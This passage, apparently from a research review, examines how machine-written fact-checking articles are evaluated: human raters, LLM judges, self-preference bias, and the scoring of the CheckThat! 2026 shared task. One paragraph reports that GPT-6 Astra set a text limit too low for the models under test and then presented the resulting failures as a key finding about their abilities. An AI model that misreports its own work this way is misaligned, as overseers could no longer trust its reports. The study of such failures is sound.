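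*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* shows that averaging ratings on scales like these can rank systems in the opposite order to the raters' true preferences. Suppose one system's two drafts score 5 and 1 for publishability, and another's score 3 and 4. The second system has the higher average, 3.5 against 3, but an editor with no time for revisions would prefer the first because only it produced an article ready to publish. Asking the editor to choose between the systems avoids this problem.

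### Asking about clarity or about publication

Raters who see texts side by side may still not judge the argument. For *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 American readers pairs of fact-checking articles about false claims, one written by a professional and one by a language model. The readers did not know that AI was involved. They said which article was clearer, which gave all the necessary information and which was more persuasive.

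Readers preferred the generated article in 308 of 495 comparisons for clarity, 307 for information and 306 for persuasiveness. The totals are nearly identical, which suggests that many readers formed one general impression and based all three answers on it. In their comments, readers praised the generated articles as focused, neutral and professional, and some found the human-written ones angry or cluttered.

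Readers also liked the references to reputable sources. But the models had received no sources about the claim, only their own verdict on it and two example fact-checks written by humans, so most of the citations probably came from training data. Zhou and colleagues note that citations made the articles look more professional even when they were wrong or led to sources that do not exist. The researchers did not assess the articles' factual quality, and they warn against treating readers' preferences as a sign that the articles are reliable.

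A fact-checker deciding whether to publish can't accept an invented source, however clear the article is. This may explain much of the contrast with the QRAFT trial, but the studies differ in other ways too. Zhou and colleagues used only human articles of 250 to 400 words, to keep length from affecting the choice, although the professionals' articles in their collection averaged 765 words. Readers might have preferred the professionals' longer articles, or been bored by them.

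The effect of the raters' background is hard to separate from the effect of the question they are asked. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, crowdworkers tend to judge a text more by its form than by its content, and studies with non-experts have often led to mistaken claims that a model outperforms people. Altoe and colleagues recruited experienced journalists, which should reduce this risk, but the journalists could still answer the questions about credibility and rigour from a general impression.

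### Giving raters the sources

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts assessed eight claims. For each claim, they saw an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty, and could click to open two evidence documents on screen. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. The participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

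Across all groups, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside pages only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on them. Explanations reduced checking. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the groups with explanations. A good explanation can save readers work, but a well-written one that is wrong may also discourage them from checking the evidence and finding the error.

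The system's verdict was wrong for half of the claims, and the explanations always argued for it regardless. Among participants who read explanations of the verdict, the results were:

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the explanation, 1 to 7 | 5.47 | 4.76 |
| Participants who used the verdict | 76% | 39% |

Participants rated explanations for wrong verdicts only 0.7 points less useful than explanations for correct ones, and still above the middle of the scale. Their decisions differed much more between correct and wrong verdicts. In this study, those decisions were therefore a better guide to whether a verdict was right than the usefulness ratings were. An explanation can also be useful because it exposes a mistake. One participant, for example, described spotting errors in the system's logic.

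Every participant could open the evidence, so the study does not show how much access to it improved their decisions. They still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. Professional fact-checkers would probably want to know who published the figures before relying on them.

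## Whether a language model can replace the expert rater

Professional fact-checkers have little time to rate other people's drafts, so the trials that rely on them stay small. A language model can grade an article in seconds, so if its grades matched those of professionals, researchers could get ratings for thousands of drafts instead of 48. In published comparisons, agreement between model judges and people ranges from almost none to near-perfect, depending largely on what the model assesses and whose ratings it is compared with.

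### Low cost and human-level agreement

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 chatbot answers on five qualities for $77.81, about four cents per answer, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A fact-checking article costs more to grade because it is longer, but a person also needs more time to read it. A model doesn't get tired and gets the same instructions for every article, although its scores can still vary between runs, as Prometheus 2's did.

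*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) presents some of the strongest evidence for using language models as judges. The study compared 54 models with human annotators on 1,994 items, each with a question, a correct answer and a model-generated answer. Three annotators and each model scored the generated answer 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to answer or contradicted the correct answer.

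A model first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. The researchers then calculated its kappa with each annotator, averaged the three values and compared the result with the agreement among the annotators:

z = (κ − μ) / σ

Here κ is the model's average kappa, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. Twenty-seven models reached human level, meaning their average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human mean. Four of these were more than one standard deviation above it. The second step matters because correlation is unaffected by how strict a judge is. In one of the paper's illustrations, a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

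This task is much easier than judging an argument, because the judge is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether another text matches it. People find it easy too, with an average kappa of 0.80 between annotators, far higher than between the clinical experts in the study by Joseph and colleagues. A fact-checking article has no single correct version to match, since a draft can argue differently from the expert's and be just as good.

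The test for human-level agreement also becomes less demanding when people disagree. If three fact-checkers had pairwise kappas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, μ would be 0.3 and σ about 0.16, so a judge with a kappa of only 0.15 would pass the second step. Being "as good as a human" means little when the humans barely agree, although the correlation step would probably exclude this judge.

Model judges also do well when researchers break a judgement into yes-or-no questions. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models marked which checklist items were present in answers to 101 professional tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at an average kappa of about 0.60, close to the experts' agreement with each other (0.59). Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten models reached a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians.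 This was higher than any single model or a single physician (0.67), though the confidence intervals overlap.

A language model could probably answer many of the questions in a fact-checking questionnaire, such as whether a draft names the speaker and gives the date of the claim. Judging whether the evidence is enough to justify the verdict is no easier when the question is phrased as yes-or-no.

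### Medical and legal texts

Healthcare researchers have tested model judges on texts ranging from discharge summaries to counselling. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the results of those that reported common measures of agreement with experts.

| Measure | Studies compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
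| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The lower correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts rated on several qualities at once. For example, GPT-4o's correlation with experts was only 0.48 on counselling responses. Model judges did better when the task was narrow and the rubric explicit. Fact-checking articles are long, open-ended and rated on several criteria, so their correlations are more likely to fall in the lower half of the range.

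Li and colleagues also describe judges that reward fluent writing despite factual errors, or treat clear organisation as completeness and a confident tone as expertise. In one study of clinical summaries, judges' scores sometimes correlated less closely with experts' scores than BERTScore did. A judge with these biases could give a high score for argument to a tidy, confident summary of the sources that ends with "the claim is therefore false".

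The most common judge in the review was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models may well do better, but we cannot tell from these figures by how much.

Court judgments are closer to fact-checks because they also have to explain how the evidence and rules lead to a decision. *AppellateGen* (2026) tests models on writing appeal judgments. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the paper reports how closely a language model's scores followed theirs on each criterion.

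| Criterion | Correlation with legal experts |
|---|---|
| Consistency of the verdict | 0.77 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.71 |
| Application of the law | 0.63 |
| Consistency of the facts | 0.45 |

This is the best evidence here that a model can judge reasoning. Surprisingly, the model did worse on facts than on reasoning. But if each case contributed one pair of scores, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 0.54 to 0.83 for reasoning and from 0.20 to 0.65 for facts, so it is somewhat uncertain which the model judges better. The correlation for reasoning could also partly reflect general quality, if the worst judgments were weak in every respect.

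A smaller legal study had less encouraging results. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026), researchers extracted passages meant to explain the predicted outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. They then asked a legal expert and several models from the Gemma, Llama and Mixtral families directly whether these passages were sufficient. With a few of the expert's explanations as examples, nearly all the models reached "fair" agreement with the expert, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. However, the confidence intervals were too wide for these values to be reliable, partly because there were only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with one another about the same document. Only one expert took part in this comparison, so we can't tell whether a second lawyer would have agreed any better.

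### How the panel changes the result

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows why it is misleading to treat a judge's "agreement with humans" as a fixed property of the model, as researchers often do. The study used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The last column shows how well one expert's ratings matched those of the other two.

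| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | One expert and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.722 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.934 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.794 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.595 |

The judge looks fairly good when its scores are compared with the experts' ratings, but useless when they are compared with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did, so the two panels must have been responding to different things. The system that wrote the summary explained 18 to 34 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1 per cent in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on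 which news article the summary was about. They may have been rating how much they liked the story, but the data cannot confirm this.

From the smallest Qwen judge to the largest, the average correlation with the expert panel rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworker panel stayed close to zero. The usual check for reliable ratings would not have revealed the problem, because both panels were internally consistent, and consistency does not show that a panel suits the purpose.

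On relevance, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as one expert agreed with the others, but on the other three criteria it agreed much less well than an expert did. The comparison may be unfair to the judge, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which raised their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge had no such second round. The judge and the experts therefore differed in procedure as well as expertise, and the study does not show which difference caused the gap.

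The choice of human raters matters just as much in fact-checking. General readers preferred machine-written fact-checks in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but professionals in the QRAFT trial rated their colleagues' articles far higher than machine-written ones. A language model judge could therefore agree closely with general readers and still be a poor guide for an editor.

Agreement can also depend on how researchers combine a panel's opinions. In one study in the healthcare review, the same judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority in only 51 per cent. The first standard becomes easier to meet as the panel grows, because the judge has to match only one expert.

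### How judges respond to added errors

Researchers can avoid some of this dependence on human taste by adding errors to a text and checking whether the judge lowers its score. *Can We Trust the Judges?* describes such a test on 100 questions, with answers mostly drawn from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each correct answer and then wrote four versions with more and more factual errors. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version moves the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the last says the colonies were leaving Spanish rule.

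Each judge could see the correct answer and gave a single score for accuracy. The alternative was to check the answer claim by claim, much as FActScore does. The table shows correlations between the level of corruption and the score, so −1 would be perfect. Kendall's tau depends only on whether the scores put the versions in the right order.

| Method | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
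|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Prometheus 2 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Single score | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claim by claim | Llama 3.3 70B with an entailment classifier | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim by claim | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The two Llama rows make the fairest comparison because both methods used the same language model. In them, checking one claim at a time worked better than asking for an overall score. But the test suits claim-by-claim checking, because each successive corrupted version changes a larger share of the facts, and the claim-by-claim score is based on the share that are correct. Like FActScore, that score would hardly change if an argument were missing a step.

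The experiments date from 2025, and all the single-score judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so current judges may detect more errors. However, Li and colleagues report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but at only 0.24 once researchers had altered the concepts. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary material is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch errors. Fact-checking needs this ability most, because a subtly flawed draft does more harm than an obviously bad one.

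### Higher scores for a model's own writing

A model judge may also favour texts that it wrote, a tendency called self-preference or self-bias. A high score for its own text does not prove this bias, because the text may actually be better. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings for this purpose. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, and three trained annotators also rated each answer. The researchers fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

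judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family

The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The values a and b allow for judges that are stricter than people or spread their scores differently, which leaves g as the bonus for the judge's own work and f as the bonus for work by related models. In one of the paper's simulated examples, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge then gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one it didn't.

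The self-bias actually measured was much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers significantly higher than the human ratings would predict, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The self-bias was comparable to a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could still change the ranking because most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0.

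This method depends on the human ratings being accurate. If the annotators missed a real strength and the judge noticed it, the regression would count the difference as bias. The annotators' agreement was only 0.28 by Krippendorff's alpha, although all three gave the same rating 81 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the analysis with scores from unrelated models in place of the human ratings and got similar results.

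Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on medicine. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias is:

D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

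D is the average place the other judges give an answer minus the place given by the model that wrote it. If the others put an answer in 4.5th place on average and its writer puts it third, D is 1.5. Since all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The true bias may be slightly larger, because one of the seven other judges always came from the same family as the writer and may have shared its preference.

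The judges favoured their own answers even without being told which model had written each one, and telling them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. One possible cause is that models repeat their own mistakes. A model that misunderstands a statistic when drafting a fact-check will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and count the error as correct. No doctors ranked the answers in this comparison, so some of the difference could also come from a model being right where the other seven were wrong, though this is unlikely to be true of all eight.

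Choosing a more capable model as the judge doesn't reliably reduce its bias towards its own answers. Yang and colleagues had 20 models choose between answers of roughly equal quality and measured how much more often they picked their own than general preferences for style or position would explain. The more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Asking for a separate comparison on each aspect of quality, instead of one overall choice, reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. Two other models decided which answers were equally good, and their decisions matched human groupings in about 80 per cent of cases that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

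These experiments compare models with other models, but an evaluation of fact-checks also has to compare models with professionals. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that top the group's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees. A judge that rated their output as highly as acceptable staff work would therefore have been too generous. An earlier report on these tasks, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), shows how a model can misjudge its own work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models under test to finish, so 22 per cent of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

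A language model judge that favours machine-written text could make drafts look closer to professional articles than they are. Grading more articles would not help, because the bias would raise every draft's score. Using judges from model families that wrote none of the drafts should reduce the problem, but it won't remove a bias towards machine-like prose that all models share.

### A test for fact-checking articles

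A convincing test of a model judge would have fact-checkers and the judge score the same articles, which did not happen in the QRAFT experiment. Both should also have the same material, because if the fact-checkers open the sources and the judge sees only the article, their scores measure different things.

At least two fact-checkers should rate each article independently, so that researchers know how closely professionals agree with each other before asking whether the judge agrees with them. Researchers should report who the fact-checkers were, which organisations they worked for and whether they discussed their ratings. If one fact-checker's agreement with the rest of the panel is 0.5, a judge that also reaches 0.5 has done as well as one could reasonably expect of another fact-checker. The rubric needs work before anyone tests a judge if agreement among the fact-checkers is only 0.1.

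Researchers should also report agreement for each criterion, since a judge may be good at spotting missing citations and poor at spotting missing arguments. They should report it separately for the machine-written drafts, because a judge can correlate well with experts overall just by scoring professional articles above drafts. Suppose experts give two professional articles 5 and 5 and two drafts 4 and 2, and the judge gives 5, 5, 3 and 3. The correlation is 0.82, which would pass the first step in *Judge's Verdict*, even though the judge gave the same score to a nearly publishable draft and a bad one.

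The last requirement is planted errors of argument. An experienced fact-checker could take articles that justify their verdicts and make a small change to each. For the claim that the rise in carbon dioxide is natural, the changes might look like this:

| Change to a sound article | What a good judge should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the explanation that nature absorbs more than it releases with another emissions figure | Lower the score for argument |
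| Keep the figure for natural release but replace the one for natural uptake with background on forests | Lower the score for context |
| Replace the carbon accounting with the number of countries that signed the Paris Agreement | Lower the score for relevance |
| Change human emissions from 40 to 60 billion tonnes | Lower the score for factual support |
| Express the same argument in different words | Leave the scores unchanged |

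The replacements should be about as long as the original text, so that a judge can't succeed just by penalising shorter articles. The test also needs the reworded versions, because without them a judge that lowered its score after any change would appear perfect. Other fact-checkers should rate the altered articles too, without knowing about the changes or seeing both versions of the same article. If they also miss a planted flaw, it may have been less serious than the person who planted it thought.

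If a judge scored the flawed article lower in 80 of 100 pairs of sound and flawed articles, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Having two fact-checkers rate each article would take 400 readings, or 200 hours at half an hour each. That is a lot of work for one newsroom, but several organisations could share it. They could also reuse the articles and ratings to test later judges, at least until drafting systems start making different kinds of mistakes.

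## The CheckThat! 2026 shared task: how its score is computed

In spring 2026, teams of researchers competed in Task 3 of the CheckThat! Lab at CLEF, a conference for comparing language and search systems. They had to write fact-checking articles for the same 1,158 claims, and a program scored the results. According to Galat and Rizoiu, whose team came second, it was the first shared task on writing such articles. In a shared task, every team gets the same data and is scored with the same measures. The test phase ran from 24 April to 10 May, and the organisers released the leaderboard four days later.

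PolitiFact checked 686 of the test claims, AFP Fact Check (part of the French news agency) checked 253, and Snopes checked only 171. The test set therefore can't include all 220 difficult Snopes claims in the organisers' plan.

### Less reliance on the expert's article

In that plan, Struß and colleagues gave two reasons for moving away from similarity to the reference. They wanted to know how useful the systems are to professional fact-checkers, not how closely their articles resemble an expert's. They also wanted to prevent cheating, because many of the expert articles were already on the web and a team could have looked them up.

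They still kept one reference-based measure, the entailment score. As the CheckThat! Lab page sets out, the final score M is the plain average of four measures:

M = (E + P + R + C) / 4

E is the entailment score, P and R are citation precision and recall, and C is evidence coverage. The original plan had three measures, one of which was citation correctness. Splitting it into precision and recall raised its weight from a third of the score to half.

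If a team had submitted the expert's own article word for word, E would be close to 1, but without citations in the required format the other three measures would be 0. M would then be about 0.25, lower than the 0.272 of the organisers' baseline, a small language model with a single prompt. Copying alone therefore doesn't earn a high score, but it is awkward that a professional's article would score below the baseline because of how its links are formatted.

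A more careful cheat could cite every source. If 30 per cent of the citations passed, M would be (1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1) / 4 = 0.65, well above the winning score. The organisers withheld the test references from the teams, but a team could still copy any that it found online. There is no sign that anybody cheated, and the low entailment scores on the leaderboard suggest that nobody copied on a large scale.

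### Entailment in chunks of three sentences

As in the QRAFT experiment, the entailment score averages the highest entailment probabilities in both directions, but here the RoBERTa classifier compares chunks of three sentences instead of single sentences.

Larger units help with draft sentences that combine information, because one chunk can contain facts that the expert gave in neighbouring sentences. But a chunk follows from another only if all three of its sentences do, so one sentence of harmless background can make the whole chunk fail even if the other two sentences follow.

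The score also depends on where the chunk boundaries fall. A draft might copy a nine-sentence reference and add one new sentence at the start. The reference would split into sentences 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the draft into the new sentence with 1–2, then 3–5, 6–8, and 9 alone. Only the draft's last chunk follows from a single chunk of the reference, so the measure, strictly applied, would give this near-perfect copy a very low score.

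The classifier is probably less strict than this, since it estimates probabilities rather than applying logic. When Galat and Rizoiu added one stock sentence to the opening of their articles, the entailment score fell by 0.032. They attribute the drop to content that matched nothing in the references, though the shifted chunk boundaries could also have contributed. They also conclude that chunks written in the style of the references score higher whatever facts they contain. They inferred this from which of their changes helped and did not test it separately, for example by putting false statements into prose that matched the references' style.

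### Citation precision and recall

Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced the two citation measures in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) summarises recall as the share of a text's sentences that follow from the passages they cite, and precision as the share of citations that help support their sentence. The competition uses the same names, but the teams' descriptions of the scorer differ from these definitions in several ways.

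The scorer recognises a citation only if the sentence ends with a bracket containing the word "source", a colon and one or more web addresses. It passes the sentence and the text of the cited page to Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, which answers yes or no to whether the page supports the sentence. Hasan and colleagues give the clearest account of what follows. For each cited sentence:

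- recall is 1 if all the cited sources, taken together, support the sentence, and otherwise 0;
- precision is 1 if recall is 1 and every cited source is necessary, so that removing any of them would leave the sentence unsupported.

If a sentence has only one source, the two values are always the same. A team that never cites two sources for the same sentence therefore gets the same number for both, and that number makes up half of its final score.

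The rule on necessary sources conflicts with good practice. Suppose a statistical office and a central bank both report unemployment of 8 per cent, and the writer cites both. Either source is enough on its own, so neither is necessary and precision is 0. Both citations should count under the original measure, as the 2024 paper summarises it, because each can help to support the sentence. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* reports that the fact-checkers in the QRAFT trial noted that professional articles usually merge similar evidence into one concise argument and cite all the sources to strengthen it.

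### Sentences without citations

In the original measure, a sentence with no citation lowers recall because it does not follow from any cited passage. The competition's scorer apparently ignores such sentences. Hasan and colleagues write that it computes both measures "per cited sentence", and Galat and Rizoiu describe recall as the share of cited sentences that the judge accepts.

The stock-sentence experiment fits this. Entailment fell by 0.032, which alone would lower the four-part mean by 0.008, and the mean fell by 0.007. The fall in entailment therefore accounts for the whole fall in the mean, with no sign of a loss in recall. If uncited sentences counted, recall should have fallen too, assuming the added sentence had no citation.

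An article with no readable citations gets 0 for precision and recall. Galat and Rizoiu checked 20 articles from a sample submission by another model and found that five had no readable citations because of their formatting.

Ignoring uncited sentences can be reasonable. In a fact-check, the sentence that explains why the figures make a claim misleading is often the writer's own reasoning, and no source contains it. The original measure would count that sentence as a failure, while the competition's version ignores it. But the competition's version also ignores invented facts if they have no citation, so a model can include them without affecting its precision or recall.

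### How far to trust the citation judge

Gao and colleagues' automatic measures agreed with human labels in 85.1 per cent of cases for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision. People agreed with the method on only 66.1 per cent of the citations it flagged as irrelevant, because its classifier could not recognise a source that supports part of a sentence. These figures are weak evidence about the competition, which uses a different judge, Llama-3.2-1B. None of the papers by the three teams discussed here compares that model's answers with human ones.

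One of Galat and Rizoiu's results raises serious doubts about the judge. Their simplest program copied a sentence from each source and cited that source. Such a sentence should always count as supported, since the page contains it, yet precision and recall on the test set were only 0.335. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because many source files contain only menus or error messages, and a menu fragment makes no real claim for a page to support. But this seems unlikely to account for two thirds of the citations. Galat and Rizoiu also call the judge generous towards short, literal sentences, which is hard to reconcile with such low scores.

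During the competition, the organisers also corrected the part of the scorer that reads citations, and the precision and recall of Galat and Rizoiu's final system fell from 0.389 to 0.299 although its articles were the same. Running the judge on a different type of processor changed the final score by 0.01 to 0.02, and downloading the model again without checking the version could change it by up to 0.01. The order of the systems stayed the same on different hardware, so the leaderboard ranking should not depend on the hardware, but a score computed later on another machine is not strictly comparable with the leaderboard scores.

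### Evidence coverage

Coverage is the easiest measure to compute:

C = (supplied sources that the article cites at least once) / (all supplied sources)

The task page describes this measure as the proportion of the evidence that is "correctly cited", which suggests that a source counts only if it supports the sentence that cites it. Hasan and colleagues describe a simpler test, as do Galat and Rizoiu, in which the source's web address only has to appear in a citation. Under this test, a source counts even if the judge has rejected the sentence that cites it.

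Each test claim has 7.8 sources on average, so citing one more of them adds about 0.13 to C and 0.03 to the final score. To gain as much from entailment, a team would have to raise E by 0.13, nearly the whole difference between the worst and best teams on that measure.

### An invented article with four sources

A hypothetical example is the claim that unemployment doubled under the governor, which a fact-checker has rated half true. The system receives four sources: the state's unemployment figures (A), those of neighbouring states (B), a timeline of the pandemic (C) and a transcript of the politician's speech (D). It writes nine sentences.

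| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A politician said in a speech that unemployment doubled under the governor. | – | – | – |
| 2. The rate was 4 per cent when the governor took office. | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Two years later it was 8 per cent. | A | 1 | 1 |
| 4. It also doubled in the neighbouring states. | B | 1 | 1 |
| 5. A pandemic began during those two years. | A, C | 1 | 0 |
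| 6. Most of the lost jobs were in tourism. | B | 0 | 0 |
| 7. The figures in the claim are therefore right. | – | – | – |
| 8. But the same rise under other governors means they do not show that this one caused it. | – | – | – |
| 9. The claim is half true. | – | – | – |

Sentence 5 fails on precision because the timeline alone supports it and the unemployment figures add nothing. Sentence 6 fails on both measures because Source B contains nothing about tourism. Of the five cited sentences, four pass on recall and three on precision, so R = 4/5 = 0.80 and P = 3/5 = 0.60. The article cites three of the four sources, so C = 3/4 = 0.75.

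For entailment, the draft has three chunks. Suppose their highest probabilities are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, which average 0.40. The reference has 12 sentences and so four chunks, with highest probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, which average 0.20. E is the mean of 0.40 and 0.20, or 0.30. The final score is:

M = (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.6125

Small edits show what the score responds to. The table assumes that adding or removing a citation leaves entailment unchanged.

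| Edit | E | P | R | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.613 |
| Remove the citation from sentence 6 but keep the sentence | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.700 |
| Cite D in sentence 1, and the judge accepts it | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.700 |
| Cite D in sentence 1, and the judge rejects it | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.617 |
| Delete sentence 8 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.607 |

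The unsupported statement about tourism lowers the article's score by almost 0.09, but only if it has a citation. Citing the transcript raises the score slightly even if the judge rejects the citation, because the gain in coverage outweighs the loss in precision and recall.

Sentence 8 is the argument that connects the figures to the verdict. The last row assumes the worst case for entailment, in which the scores for the draft's last chunk and for the reference chunk with the expert's argument both drop to zero. Even then, deleting sentence 8 lowers the overall score by only about 0.005.

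### The official results

Galat and Rizoiu reproduce the full leaderboard. They submitted the UTS entry, Truong and Tian submitted the DS GT CheckThat entry, and Hasan and colleagues submitted the Sourceminds entry.

| Rank | Entry | Mean | Entailment | Coverage | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | 0.546 | 0.278 | 0.563 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 2 | UTS | 0.484 | 0.341 | 0.996 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
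| 3 | DS GT CheckThat | 0.428 | 0.295 | 0.902 | 0.276 | 0.240 |
| 4 | Facty | 0.427 | 0.229 | 0.995 | 0.254 | 0.231 |
| 5 | UCPH RMT | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.993 | 0.174 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Ro | 0.398 | 0.321 | 0.343 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| 7 | Team AKSH | 0.378 | 0.329 | 0.564 | 0.318 | 0.301 |
| 8 | Sourceminds | 0.329 | 0.245 | 0.394 | 0.339 | 0.337 |
| 9 | CheckMate | 0.328 | 0.221 | 0.391 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
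| 10 | KNU Fact | 0.312 | 0.227 | 0.440 | 0.295 | 0.287 |
| 11 | Shtian | 0.220 | 0.279 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.194 |
| – | Baseline | 0.272 | 0.298 | 0.329 | 0.240 | 0.223 |

The baseline is GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, given a single prompt. Truong and Tian report that it received the first 4,000 characters of each source and that nobody corrected its citations afterwards. Ten of the 11 entries beat it on the final score, but only four beat it on entailment, and the winner was not one of them.

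Entailment varied far less than the other measures, from 0.221 to 0.364. Because each measure counts for a quarter of the final score, that range changes the score by at most 0.036, less than the winner's lead of 0.062 over second place. Coverage ranged from 0.210 to 0.996, which changes the score by up to almost 0.2. Entailment, the only measure that involves the expert's article, therefore had little influence on the ranking despite its equal weight.

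Length explains some of the low entailment scores. The reference articles average 2,105 words, while Hasan and colleagues told their system to write 250 to 450 words. If every chunk of a 400-word draft perfectly matched a different part of the reference, the draft would cover only about a fifth of it, and E would be about 0.6. Their system scored only 0.245, so something besides length must also have lowered the score, probably differences in content or wording and classifier errors.

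Some neighbouring systems in the ranking are effectively tied. Third and fourth are 0.001 apart, as are eighth and ninth. When Galat and Rizoiu compared two versions of their system on the three measures that don't need the reference, the margin of error for the difference was about 0.005. The margin is probably wider for systems by different teams, since their scores vary more from claim to claim.

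The teams' papers give different numbers of participants. Truong and Tian write that they came third out of nine teams, and Galat and Rizoiu that they came second out of 11. The leaderboard lists 11 names, so there were 11 entries, but some teams may have entered twice. "Shtian", in last place, resembles the name of Shuyu Tian, who co-wrote the paper on the third-placed system. This is only a guess, and it would explain just one of the two extra entries.

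Accounts also differ on which submission counted. According to the task page, the organisers would rank each team by its last valid submission, but Galat and Rizoiu write that the best one counted. Teams could submit as often as they liked, so counting the best submission would favour those that tried many versions.

### The missing ranking of writing quality

Struß and colleagues had planned a second assessment. At the end of the test phase, a model judge would compare the teams' articles in pairs, and the organisers would turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A win against a highly rated opponent raises a rating more than a win against a weak one. In the standard version, an entry with rating a should beat one with rating b with probability:

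1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. Depending on the judge's instructions, such a ranking could have covered qualities that the main score leaves out, like clarity and perhaps the strength of the argument. It would also have introduced the biases of model judges, and it would not have shown whether the best entry was good enough to publish.

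No such ranking appears to have come out. The leaderboard has no column for it, and none of the three teams mentions an Elo rating for its articles. It would most naturally appear in the organisers' overview of the task, by Sahnan, Chakraborty and Nakov. All three teams cite this overview, and Galat and Rizoiu list it as forthcoming in the CLEF 2026 working notes.

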